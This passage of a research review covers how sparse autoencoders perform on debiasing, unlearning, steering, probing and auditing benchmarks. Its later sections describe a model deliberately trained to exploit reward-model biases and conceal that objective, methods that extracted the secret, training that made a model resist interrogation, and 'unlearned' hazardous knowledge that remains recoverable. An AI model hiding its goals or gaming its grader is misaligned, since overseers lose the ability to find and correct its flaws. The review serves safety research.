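SHIFT is meant for someone who does not know which cue a classifier relies on, like the engineer with the X-rays in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. SCR leaves out the problem of identifying the cue, because its program is given gender as the cue and gender labels for finding the latents.

Anyone with balanced examples and both sets of labels could train a new classifier on them. The clean probe in the SCR formula is made this way, so an SAE with a perfect score of 1 only matches this simple method. Other researchers have also developed ways to erase a known concept from activations without an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues state that their aim was to compare SAEs with one another, not to improve on these methods. A high SCR score is therefore no reason to choose an SAE over a simpler tool.

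Even the original experiment may have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports an experiment that deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased training data. A classifier trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% on its worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because the classifier used an earlier layer of the model than Marks and colleagues did. On the same layer, it reached only 86.5%, though a person who wants a working classifier can use whichever layer works best.

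The post also reports the result of removing only the 10 of the 55 latents that belong to the embedding, the stage where a model looks up each token before using its context. This gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. An SAE that had learned only individual words could therefore have done well. The post concludes that these biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

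Word deletion works only if someone already suspects that gender is the cue, whereas SHIFT could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. But the original experiment is weak evidence of this, because the researchers who judged the latents had also built the dataset and knew the cue. A stronger test would hide the cue from them and use concepts that matter more for safety and are harder to spot in single words. The post suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, or to make a reward model, which grades another model's answers during training, less likely to favour flattery.

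### Benchmarks that disagree

A method that works on one misleading cue may not work on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked whether benchmarks for methods that don't use interpretability tools agree with each other. In published results for 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph hints at the type of bird, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

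Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one classifier normally and another that gives more weight to small groups. They then calculate

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted classifier) / P(correct labels | ordinary classifier)]

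for the group on which performance is worst. A high K means that the misleading cue causes much of the difficulty. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ one of −0.47, so NICO++ seems to be hard mainly for other reasons. One popular benchmark, ImageNetBG, failed all three requirements, and MultiNLI, a language benchmark, failed the third.

They advise finding the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of the problem at hand, and using the method that did best there. On five of eight datasets, this did at least as well as choosing by average score, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones. The gains over choosing by the average of all benchmarks were small, about 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

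None of the 22 methods used an SAE and most of the benchmarks use images, so these results are only indirectly relevant to SCR. But SCR draws all eight of its class pairs from two sources, biographies and product reviews, and the cue is always gender or the reviewer's sentiment. Averaging over the pairs reduces the influence of any one pair, but it cannot show whether an SAE would separate a good answer from one that merely wins approval.

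## Removing a body of knowledge from a model

Unlearning means removing something a trained model has learned while keeping the rest. Developers may want to remove errors, private data that someone has asked them to delete, or dangerous knowledge such as the biology behind weapons. Unlearning can also test an SAE. If the SAE has separate latents for dangerous biology, suppressing them should remove that knowledge and little else. Unlike SCR and TPP, an unlearning test measures the model's own answers, and it covers a whole subject, whereas RAVEL covers single facts.

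### How SAEBench scores it

Farrell, Lau and Conmy introduced the procedure in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), and Karvonen and colleagues turned it into a score for *SAEBench*. The procedure uses two multiple-choice exams. WMDP-bio covers biology that could help someone cause mass harm, and MMLU covers general school and university subjects.

The program first runs the SAE over about a million tokens of biology text and a million tokens of Wikipedia articles, and counts how often each latent fires. It throws out latents whose firing rate on the Wikipedia text exceeds a limit, either 0.1% or 1%. It then keeps the 10 or 20 remaining latents that fire most often on the biology text. Next, it runs the model on both exams. Whenever one of the chosen latents fires, the program sets its strength to a negative number, from −25 to −200, which pushes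 the activation in the opposite direction. The two limits, two latent counts and four negative values make 16 versions of the edit.

The program counts only questions that the unedited model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options, so accuracy starts at 1.00 on both exams. It discards every version of the edit that does not keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99. The score is one minus the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining versions. Suppose one version lowers biology accuracy to 0.92 and MMLU accuracy to 0.995, while a harsher one lowers them to 0.55 and 0.97. The program discards the harsher version, so the SAE scores 0.08. A model with none of the tested biology knowledge left would still get about a quarter of the four-option questions right by chance, so complete removal would score about 0.75.

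The MMLU questions come from four subjects that Karvonen and colleagues considered unrelated to biology: US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. An edit could therefore remove harmless school biology along with the dangerous kind, with little or no penalty.

A dictionary can also score well when it spreads the subject over many latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a large change to a few important latents can alter a model's behaviour even when many others represent the same concept. They therefore set latents to zero in SCR and TPP, which removes a concept only if the program has found all the latents that carry it.

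### From clamping to larger dictionaries

Farrell and colleagues tried the method on small Gemma models. Setting biology-related SAE latents to zero had little effect, but setting them to negative values made the models fail some WMDP-bio questions, with few side effects outside biology. To cover more topics, they had to suppress several latents at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing method that fine-tunes the model's weights.

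Researchers have since used SAEs for unlearning in other ways, which *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) briefly reviews. Some clamp latents only under certain conditions, as a guardrail while the model runs. Wang and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to choose the directions in which to change the model's weights. Such a change is permanent, whereas clamping stops working once the SAE is removed, which anyone with a copy of the model can do.

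Hatua and colleagues studied how much dictionary size matters. They fine-tuned four small models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, so that they knew exactly where the knowledge had come from. They then trained basic ReLU SAEs on every layer, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 latents. To make a model forget one author, they found the latents that fire more strongly on that author than on the others and weakened 50 to 500 of them, reducing the most specific ones the most.

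They measured the result as

selectivity = (rise in loss on the forgotten author) / (rise in loss on the retained authors)

with a tiny constant added above and below to avoid division by zero. A value above 1 means that the edit did more harm to what the model was supposed to forget. They also measured overlap, the number of latents active on both the forgotten and the retained authors, divided by the number active on either.

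| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 latents | Selectivity, 64,000 latents | Overlap, 4,000 latents | Overlap, 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models a great deal but did not help GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues think a larger dictionary helps when the model represents the authors distinctly enough for the SAE to give them different latents. The overlap figures mostly fit this explanation. In Llama, however, overlap barely changed between 16,000 and 64,000 latents while selectivity rose from 4.35 to 6.06, so something else must contribute. The best layer varied between models with no pattern.

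Selectivity is a ratio, so it does not show how much a model forgot. An edit that raises the loss by 0.06 on the forgotten author and 0.01 on the others scores 6, as does an edit that raises them by 3.0 and 0.5. The first would hardly change the model's answers, while the second would clearly make them worse for the forgotten author and the others. *SAEBench* avoids this problem by first setting a limit on acceptable side effects, but its rule creates another problem.

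### Scores near the floor

The *SAEBench* unlearning test shows signs of a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that good and bad candidates both score near the bottom. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million activations for each. The table gives the range of their unlearning scores.

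| Design | SAEs of each size | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 | 0.008–0.045 | 0.006–0.188 |
| BatchTopK | 2 | 0.058–0.065 | 0.084–0.168 |
| JumpReLU | 2 | 0.019–0.090 | 0.133–0.308 |
| Matryoshka | 2 | 0.011–0.034 | 0.051–0.062 |

Nine of these 24 SAEs scored 0.03 or less, so the edited model still correctly answered at least 97% of the biology questions it had known. The published scores rise in steps of about 0.0019, which implies an exam of roughly 530 questions. The difference between scores of 0.006 and 0.009 would then be two questions.

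ReLU SAEs with many active latents per token score lowest, probably in part because of the test's rules. In one such SAE, about 1,290 of 16,384 latents fire on a typical token, so the average latent fires on about 8% of tokens. Many of its latents must exceed the 1% limit on Wikipedia text, and the program discards those before the exam. The MMLU rule can also make scores jump, because the most effective version of an edit sets the score if it keeps MMLU accuracy at 0.991 but is ignored at 0.989.

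Five of the 24 SAEs scored above 0.1, so not all of them were at the floor. The larger dictionary also did better in nine of the 12 pairs that shared a design and sparsity setting, which agrees with what Hatua and colleagues found in their larger models. But SCR mostly favours smaller dictionaries, so a developer choosing a dictionary size would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests. Matryoshka, usually the strongest design on *SAEBench*, scored lower here than BatchTopK and JumpReLU at both sizes, but with only two SAEs in each group, this is weak evidence about the designs. The results do suggest caution about the earlier finding that the old ReLU design was competitive at unlearning, because designs will look alike on any test where most of them score close to zero.

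Ghosh and colleagues mainly studied how much training data an SAE needs, but their results also help check the test. They trained the same SAEs again on as little as 1% of the activations. An SAE trained on so little data should be worse. It can also be very different, as only 2% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE closely matched latents in the version trained on all the data. But using less data lowered some unlearning scores and raised others. One JumpReLU SAE scored 0.043 with 1% of the data and 0.308 with all of it, while one ReLU SAE scored 0.154 with 1% and 0.030 with all of it.

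For ReLU and BatchTopK, they compared SAEs trained on the full data with those trained on 1%, 5% and 10% of it. Five of the six comparisons showed no statistically significant difference in unlearning. SAEs may need little training data for unlearning, but each comparison used only a few pairs of SAEs and each score came from one training run, so noise could also have hidden a real difference. Ghosh and colleagues call unlearning the *SAEBench* test most sensitive to how the SAE was set up.

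The choice of layer can affect the score more than any other factor. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on Gemma Scope SAEs from three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. At the last of the three layers, scores were close to zero in both models for every dictionary size from 16,000 to a million latents. Farrell and colleagues had found much the same. A near-zero score may therefore reflect the SAE's layer rather than the quality of its dictionary. Comparisons between SAEs mean little unless the SAEs come from the same layer and have similar sparsity, and even then only large differences are worth interpreting.

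### Hidden or removed

Even if a model's exam accuracy drops reliably, the model may still contain the facts but fail to produce them in the form the exam requires. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten information when given standard tests, but not when researchers changed the questions and prompted the models strategically.

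In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared each model's neurons with those of the original to learn how each method lowered accuracy and whether the facts remained. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, not remove it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had known before. The study also tests neurons as detectors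 and for steering.

Training had changed these models' weights, so the study is not a direct test of clamping SAE latents. Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge must still be in them, and a test of clamping can show only that the model fails to use that knowledge while the SAE is running.

A high score may not show much about the dictionary either. A program could use a simple probe to detect biology text and scramble the model's activations whenever the probe fires. The model would then fail WMDP-bio but do as well as before on history and geography. The program could earn a high score without an SAE and without separating any piece of knowledge from any other. Clamping a latent to −200 whenever it fires on biology text may work similarly. A high score is therefore good evidence that some latents detect the subject reliably, but much weaker evidence that they contain what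 the model knows about it.

TOFU allows a stricter test. Its questions are about invented authors, so the model knew nothing about them before fine-tuning. Researchers could check whether the edited model responds like that earlier model to both the original questions and rephrased ones. WMDP-bio allows no such comparison, because Gemma learned the biology along with everything else. Hatua and colleagues did not run this check and measured only changes in loss. They warn against presenting their edits as certified deletion, since adversarial prompts might still recover the information.

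Hiding knowledge can be enough for some purposes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the SAE in place, and may care only that users cannot get dangerous answers. It would need to test the block against people trying to get around it, which a fixed set of multiple-choice questions does not do. A company that publishes the weights needs the knowledge removed from them, and a score obtained by clamping latents does not measure whether that has happened.

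## Detecting and steering concepts, compared with simple methods

The tests for removing cues and unlearning a subject mostly rank SAEs against one another. Someone choosing a tool also needs to know whether any SAE does better than a method that needs no dictionary. Researchers have made this comparison most carefully for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it.

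### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering on two layers each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with an SAE latent that supposedly represented it.

The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into each answer. The negative examples were Gemma's answers to other instructions, with no concept added. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 more for evaluation. The evaluation set also contained hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative could be a passage about the card game bridge.

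To detect a concept, a method scores every token in a passage, and the program combines these scores into one number. The paper describes this number as the maximum score in one place and as the average in another. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive passage gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

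In the steering test, the model answers ten randomly chosen instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a fluent answer that is all about the bridge but ignores the question scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. The table gives averages over the four layers.

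| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model judges the passage, or writes an instruction that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small change to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
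| SAE | Uses the latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with labels | Uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | Learns a direction that classifies tokens | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Classifies by word frequencies, without activations | 0.914 | not tested |

The steering ratings are whole numbers, so an answer's overall score is either 0 or at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the answers steered with an SAE got a zero on at least one of the three ratings. Even with prompting, at least 10% did. Stronger steering does not solve this, because it lowered the instruction rating for every steering method. Difference in means did somewhat better than SAEs, but not reliably. It won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons with SAEs, counting ties as half a win, while prompting won 94.5%.

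The word-count result suggests that many of the concepts were easy to detect. A classifier that used none of Gemma's internal activations nearly matched the better SAE method, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical patterns in text written by language models. They also ran a harder version in which only about 1% of passages contained the concept, as might happen in real use. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score, which penalises both missed passages and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference in means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the ordinary SAE.

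The test disadvantaged SAEs in some ways. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the latents' descriptions lean towards single words and miss abstract ideas, so a good latent could score badly because of a poor description. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use SAEs trained on the model before instruction tuning. This mismatch probably matters less, since SAEs did no better overall on Gemma-2-9B, where better-matched SAEs were available.

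Prompting also had an advantage on AxBench that it would lack in some safety work. A model will readily write about a bridge when asked. But when Lindsey's team wanted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop recognising tests, telling it to forget about tests would have brought up the idea they wanted to suppress. Users may also talk a model out of following a prompt. A steering method that loses to prompting on AxBench could still be the better choice in these cases, but AxBench cannot show this.

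### Choosing latents and neurons by their effect

A latent's description usually reflects the texts that activate it, but steering depends on what the model writes when the latent is active. The two can differ greatly. In AxBench, probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Using labels to choose an SAE latent greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

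This suggests that SAEs might steer better if we used only latents that have the right effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues did in 2025. A September 2025 copy of Stanford NLP's *AxBench* leaderboard includes their filtered latents, along with two newer methods that train directions for steering. HyperSteer trains a network to produce a direction from a description of the concept, and RePS learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

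| Method | Listed average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.917 | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| RePS | 0.720 | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, filtered latents | 0.508 | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
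| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The listed averages do not all cover the same layers. On the two layers where HyperSteer has a score, prompting averages 0.903, nearly the same as HyperSteer. On the two layers of Gemma-2-9B where filtered latents have a score, ordinary SAE steering averages 0.166, ReFT-r1 0.516 and prompting 1.074. Filtering tripled the SAE score and brought it to the same level as ReFT-r1, which learns from labelled examples, but this was still only about half the score of prompting. The leaderboard also doesn't list how many concepts each average covers. If the filter drops concepts for which no latent works, the remaining concepts are easier.

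Single neurons can be chosen in the same way, without a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons look more confusing than they are because researchers have described them by what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description does not mention John. When they looked at what neurons add to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

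In the second part of the study, which also covers unlearning, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect and steer concepts. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on both the passages that activate them and what they contribute to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering directions, they worked about as well as trained methods. If the steering result holds for other models and concepts, a developer would need a good reason to train an SAE just for steering.

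Other recent work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire gave a language model descriptions of neurons and asked it which passages would activate them. The model was right 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish those passages from random text. This is much easier than rejecting AxBench's hard negatives, so the figure does not show that a neuron would make an accurate detector.

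Successful steering is also weaker evidence of what a direction means than it may seem. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards four tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steer towards one task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so they do not show how common the problem is. But AxBench picks the best of 14 strengths for each concept, and a direction that steers well at one strength may do something quite different at another.

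### Sparse probing

Detection matters for safety because an accurate detector that needs little compute could monitor everything a model reads and writes. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents as its inputs. Its supporters hoped it would pick out the few concepts that matter and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, which should help most when the data is poor.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents with other methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. One task is to identify which headlines made the front page, and another is to judge whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token, found the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on them. For comparison, they used the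 full activation with logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression that first compresses the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With so many methods and tasks, an SAE probe will do best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has the other methods. They picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. When the validation data did not resemble the test data, they instead compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

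| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAEs |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
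| Shifted data | Test examples altered in eight tasks, for example by translation | Logistic regression generally did better |

In the difficult conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, often enough that they could have improved the results. They did well on the validation data but no better than the alternatives on the test data.

In one of the shifted tasks, the probe had to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", and the researchers translated the test sentences into French. A latent whose description mentioned living rooms scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 after the translation. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description was accurate but did not indicate that the latent depended on English. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved results on this task slightly, but by much less than the translation had lowered them.

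Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks, which is consistent with the conflicts between scores in *SAEBench*.

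### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more detailed version of the shifted-data test on a task closer to real safety work. They trained probes to detect whether a user was asking Gemma-2-9B for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop the model from refusing. These requests still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request that the model did not have to carry out, for instance because the user only asked for its word count.

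The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. To pass, a probe had to detect harmful intent in a new form.

An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single SAE latent could fit the training data well. A probe with about 20 latents handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the shifted set, although Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

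They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activation on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, which testing only on familiar ones would hardly have revealed.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what to conclude about SAEs in general. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. Alternatively, their SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. The result was one of several that led the team to cut back its SAE research. It agrees with the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues, but the two studies are not fully independent because they shared some researchers.

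### Concepts that nobody has named

In a reply to the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, the lead author of the SHIFT experiment, argued that sparse probing does not test the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he said, a probe using a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the probing experiment tested a broader idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts.

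Another commenter pointed out that the task starts from a human concept with labelled examples, which is what a linear probe is for. The model might represent something slightly different from what people mean by harmful intent. An SAE that accurately captured the model's version would then score worse, because that version doesn't quite match the human labels. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE latents predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

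Nanda replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is useful in practice and that a tool should do reasonably well at it. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but he took the wide gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He agreed, however, that SAEs are most promising for discovery and generating hypotheses.

AxBench and the probing tests cannot measure discovery, because the researcher supplies the concept. In the same studies, however, researchers using SAEs found things that nobody had been looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They corrected the data before running the main experiment, whose result counts against SAEs. The correction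 helped the linear probe as well.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar success with a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often did not match the official labels, and many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In a second dataset, they used a latent that fired on punctuation to find that AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop, while human-written texts more often ended in a space.

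In both cases, the researchers later found the same flaw with logistic regression. In the punctuation case, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation marks. A simpler method can therefore reveal such flaws, but the researchers already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues, who had not tried the simpler method, were unsure whether they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. A fair test of discovery would give the same flawed dataset to people with and without an SAE, tell neither group what was wrong, and compare how many flaws each found.

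Marks attributes perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovery, and more to correcting a model, as SHIFT did with gender, when no available data isolates the problem. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that this situation would come up often, because anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could instead create the missing data.

AxBench supports the doubt for simple concepts, since a language model can easily write labelled examples of them. It is less relevant to one of Marks's harder examples, which is telling whether a model is reporting what it believes or what it thinks people believe. When people are wrong about the answer to a question, they cannot label which of the two the model is reporting.

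### What a fair comparison requires

Methods should be compared with access to the same labels. On AxBench, the standard SAE method scored 0.695 on detection without using any of the 144 training examples, while the probe scored 0.940 using all of them. When Wu and colleagues let the SAE method use the examples to choose a latent, its score rose to 0.917. Most of the apparent gap between SAEs and probes therefore came from the labels. Keyword search is a fair baseline for a method that uses no labels, such as choosing neurons by their descriptions. A trained classifier is still worth including because it shows how much a user would gain by collecting labels.

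Each method should also get the same data, in a form it can use. An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for SAE probes when it used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. It processed the baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each number in the activation. This made the baseline weak, because those numbers mean little individually.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much access to the whole prompt affects the comparison between SAE probes and baselines on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that used only the last token won 2.2% of the time. When the probes could use the whole prompt but the baselines still could not, the probes won 19.6% of the time. The researchers then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

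Compute is harder to equalise, because an SAE takes a lot of it to train but then covers thousands of concepts. Comparing methods on one concept makes the SAE look wasteful, so it would be fairer to divide its training compute among all the concepts that someone will actually use. Supervised methods are still cheap for thousands of concepts, though. Stanford NLP puts the cost of generating data at less than $0.01 per concept, or under $160 for 16,000 concepts, and a difference in means takes almost no further compute. An SAE could still be worth training if it finds concepts that nobody would have thought to list.

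Each method should also get the same amount of tuning, none of it on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues chose from ten settings for each probing method. They warn that if researchers train probes on many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test data, they will find an advantage that a practitioner could not reproduce. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising SAE results fooled them more than once, and that the gains disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

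The method under test needs the same care. On Gemma-2-9B, choosing better latents tripled the SAE's steering score without changing the dictionary, so AxBench had first compared well-developed alternatives with a poorly used SAE.

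## Auditing games, from human teams to automated agents

Auditing games directly test whether researchers can discover a model's flaws. A red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other researchers, who know nothing about the training, try to find it. Because the red team knows what the flaw is, it can grade their reports. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

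### A model trained to please its grader

Sam Marks, who led the SHIFT experiment, and colleagues ran the game that the later work in this section builds on. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains how the red team prepared the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The reward model that scores a chatbot's answers during training imitates human judgement imperfectly, so the chatbot might learn to exploit its errors. The researchers invented 52 such errors, or "biases", including that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette, and that they mark down advice to see a doctor.

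The researchers first trained Haiku on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed all 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them in its answers. The resulting model readily cited a high score as its goal, so they also trained it never to give this reason.

The researchers left five of the 52 biases out of the second stage of training to test what the model had learned. The biases have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models have them, so a model that had only learned to exploit the other 47 would not be expected to exploit these five. This model did exploit them, along with new biases that the researchers mentioned only in a prompt. They concluded that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models favour, which was the aim the auditors had to find.

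### Four teams of auditors

Four teams investigated the model. According to a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, only two of them had SAEs, and one team had neither the weights nor any training data and could only exchange messages with the model. The other three had a representative sample of the training data. After a period of free investigation, the red team told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. The teams then had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

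Auditors who talked to the model found many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked why, the model answered vaguely that it added depth of flavour. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also had the model continue what looked like a private note, and the continuation sometimes mentioned taking care not to bring up reward models.

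All three teams with training data won. They did so by finding the small set of documents about reward models in the data. They could then read the list of biases or ask the model for everything it knew about them. The black-box team, which did not have the training data, failed.

This is weaker evidence for the importance of training data than it looks. If data access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also points out that there may be no small part of the training data that fully explains a real fault.

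The researchers did find ways around the model's secrecy that need no data. They had trained the model to hide its biases when it spoke as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. When it wrote both sides, its "user" sometimes asked revealing questions. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that this exposed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having the model complete a third-person sentence about why the assistant behaved strangely did so in 11.4%. A patient black-box auditor who knew these methods might therefore have done better.

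Sheshadri and colleagues then built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They had an automated interrogator try to extract the model's secret and trained the model to resist, after which both tricks almost entirely stopped working. A black-box auditor's chance of success depends heavily on how much effort the red team puts into concealment.

### SAEs against a search engine

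The fastest team to succeed used SAEs, and one of its researchers found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model text such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the active latents until it found one that fired on training data about reward-model biases. This astonished the red team at first, because the SAE seemed to have extracted something the model was concealing.

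The researchers then tested a simpler explanation by typing the same sentence into a semantic search engine, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search engine found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems doing things nobody intended, so an auditor could use the sentence to find the documents without looking inside the model.

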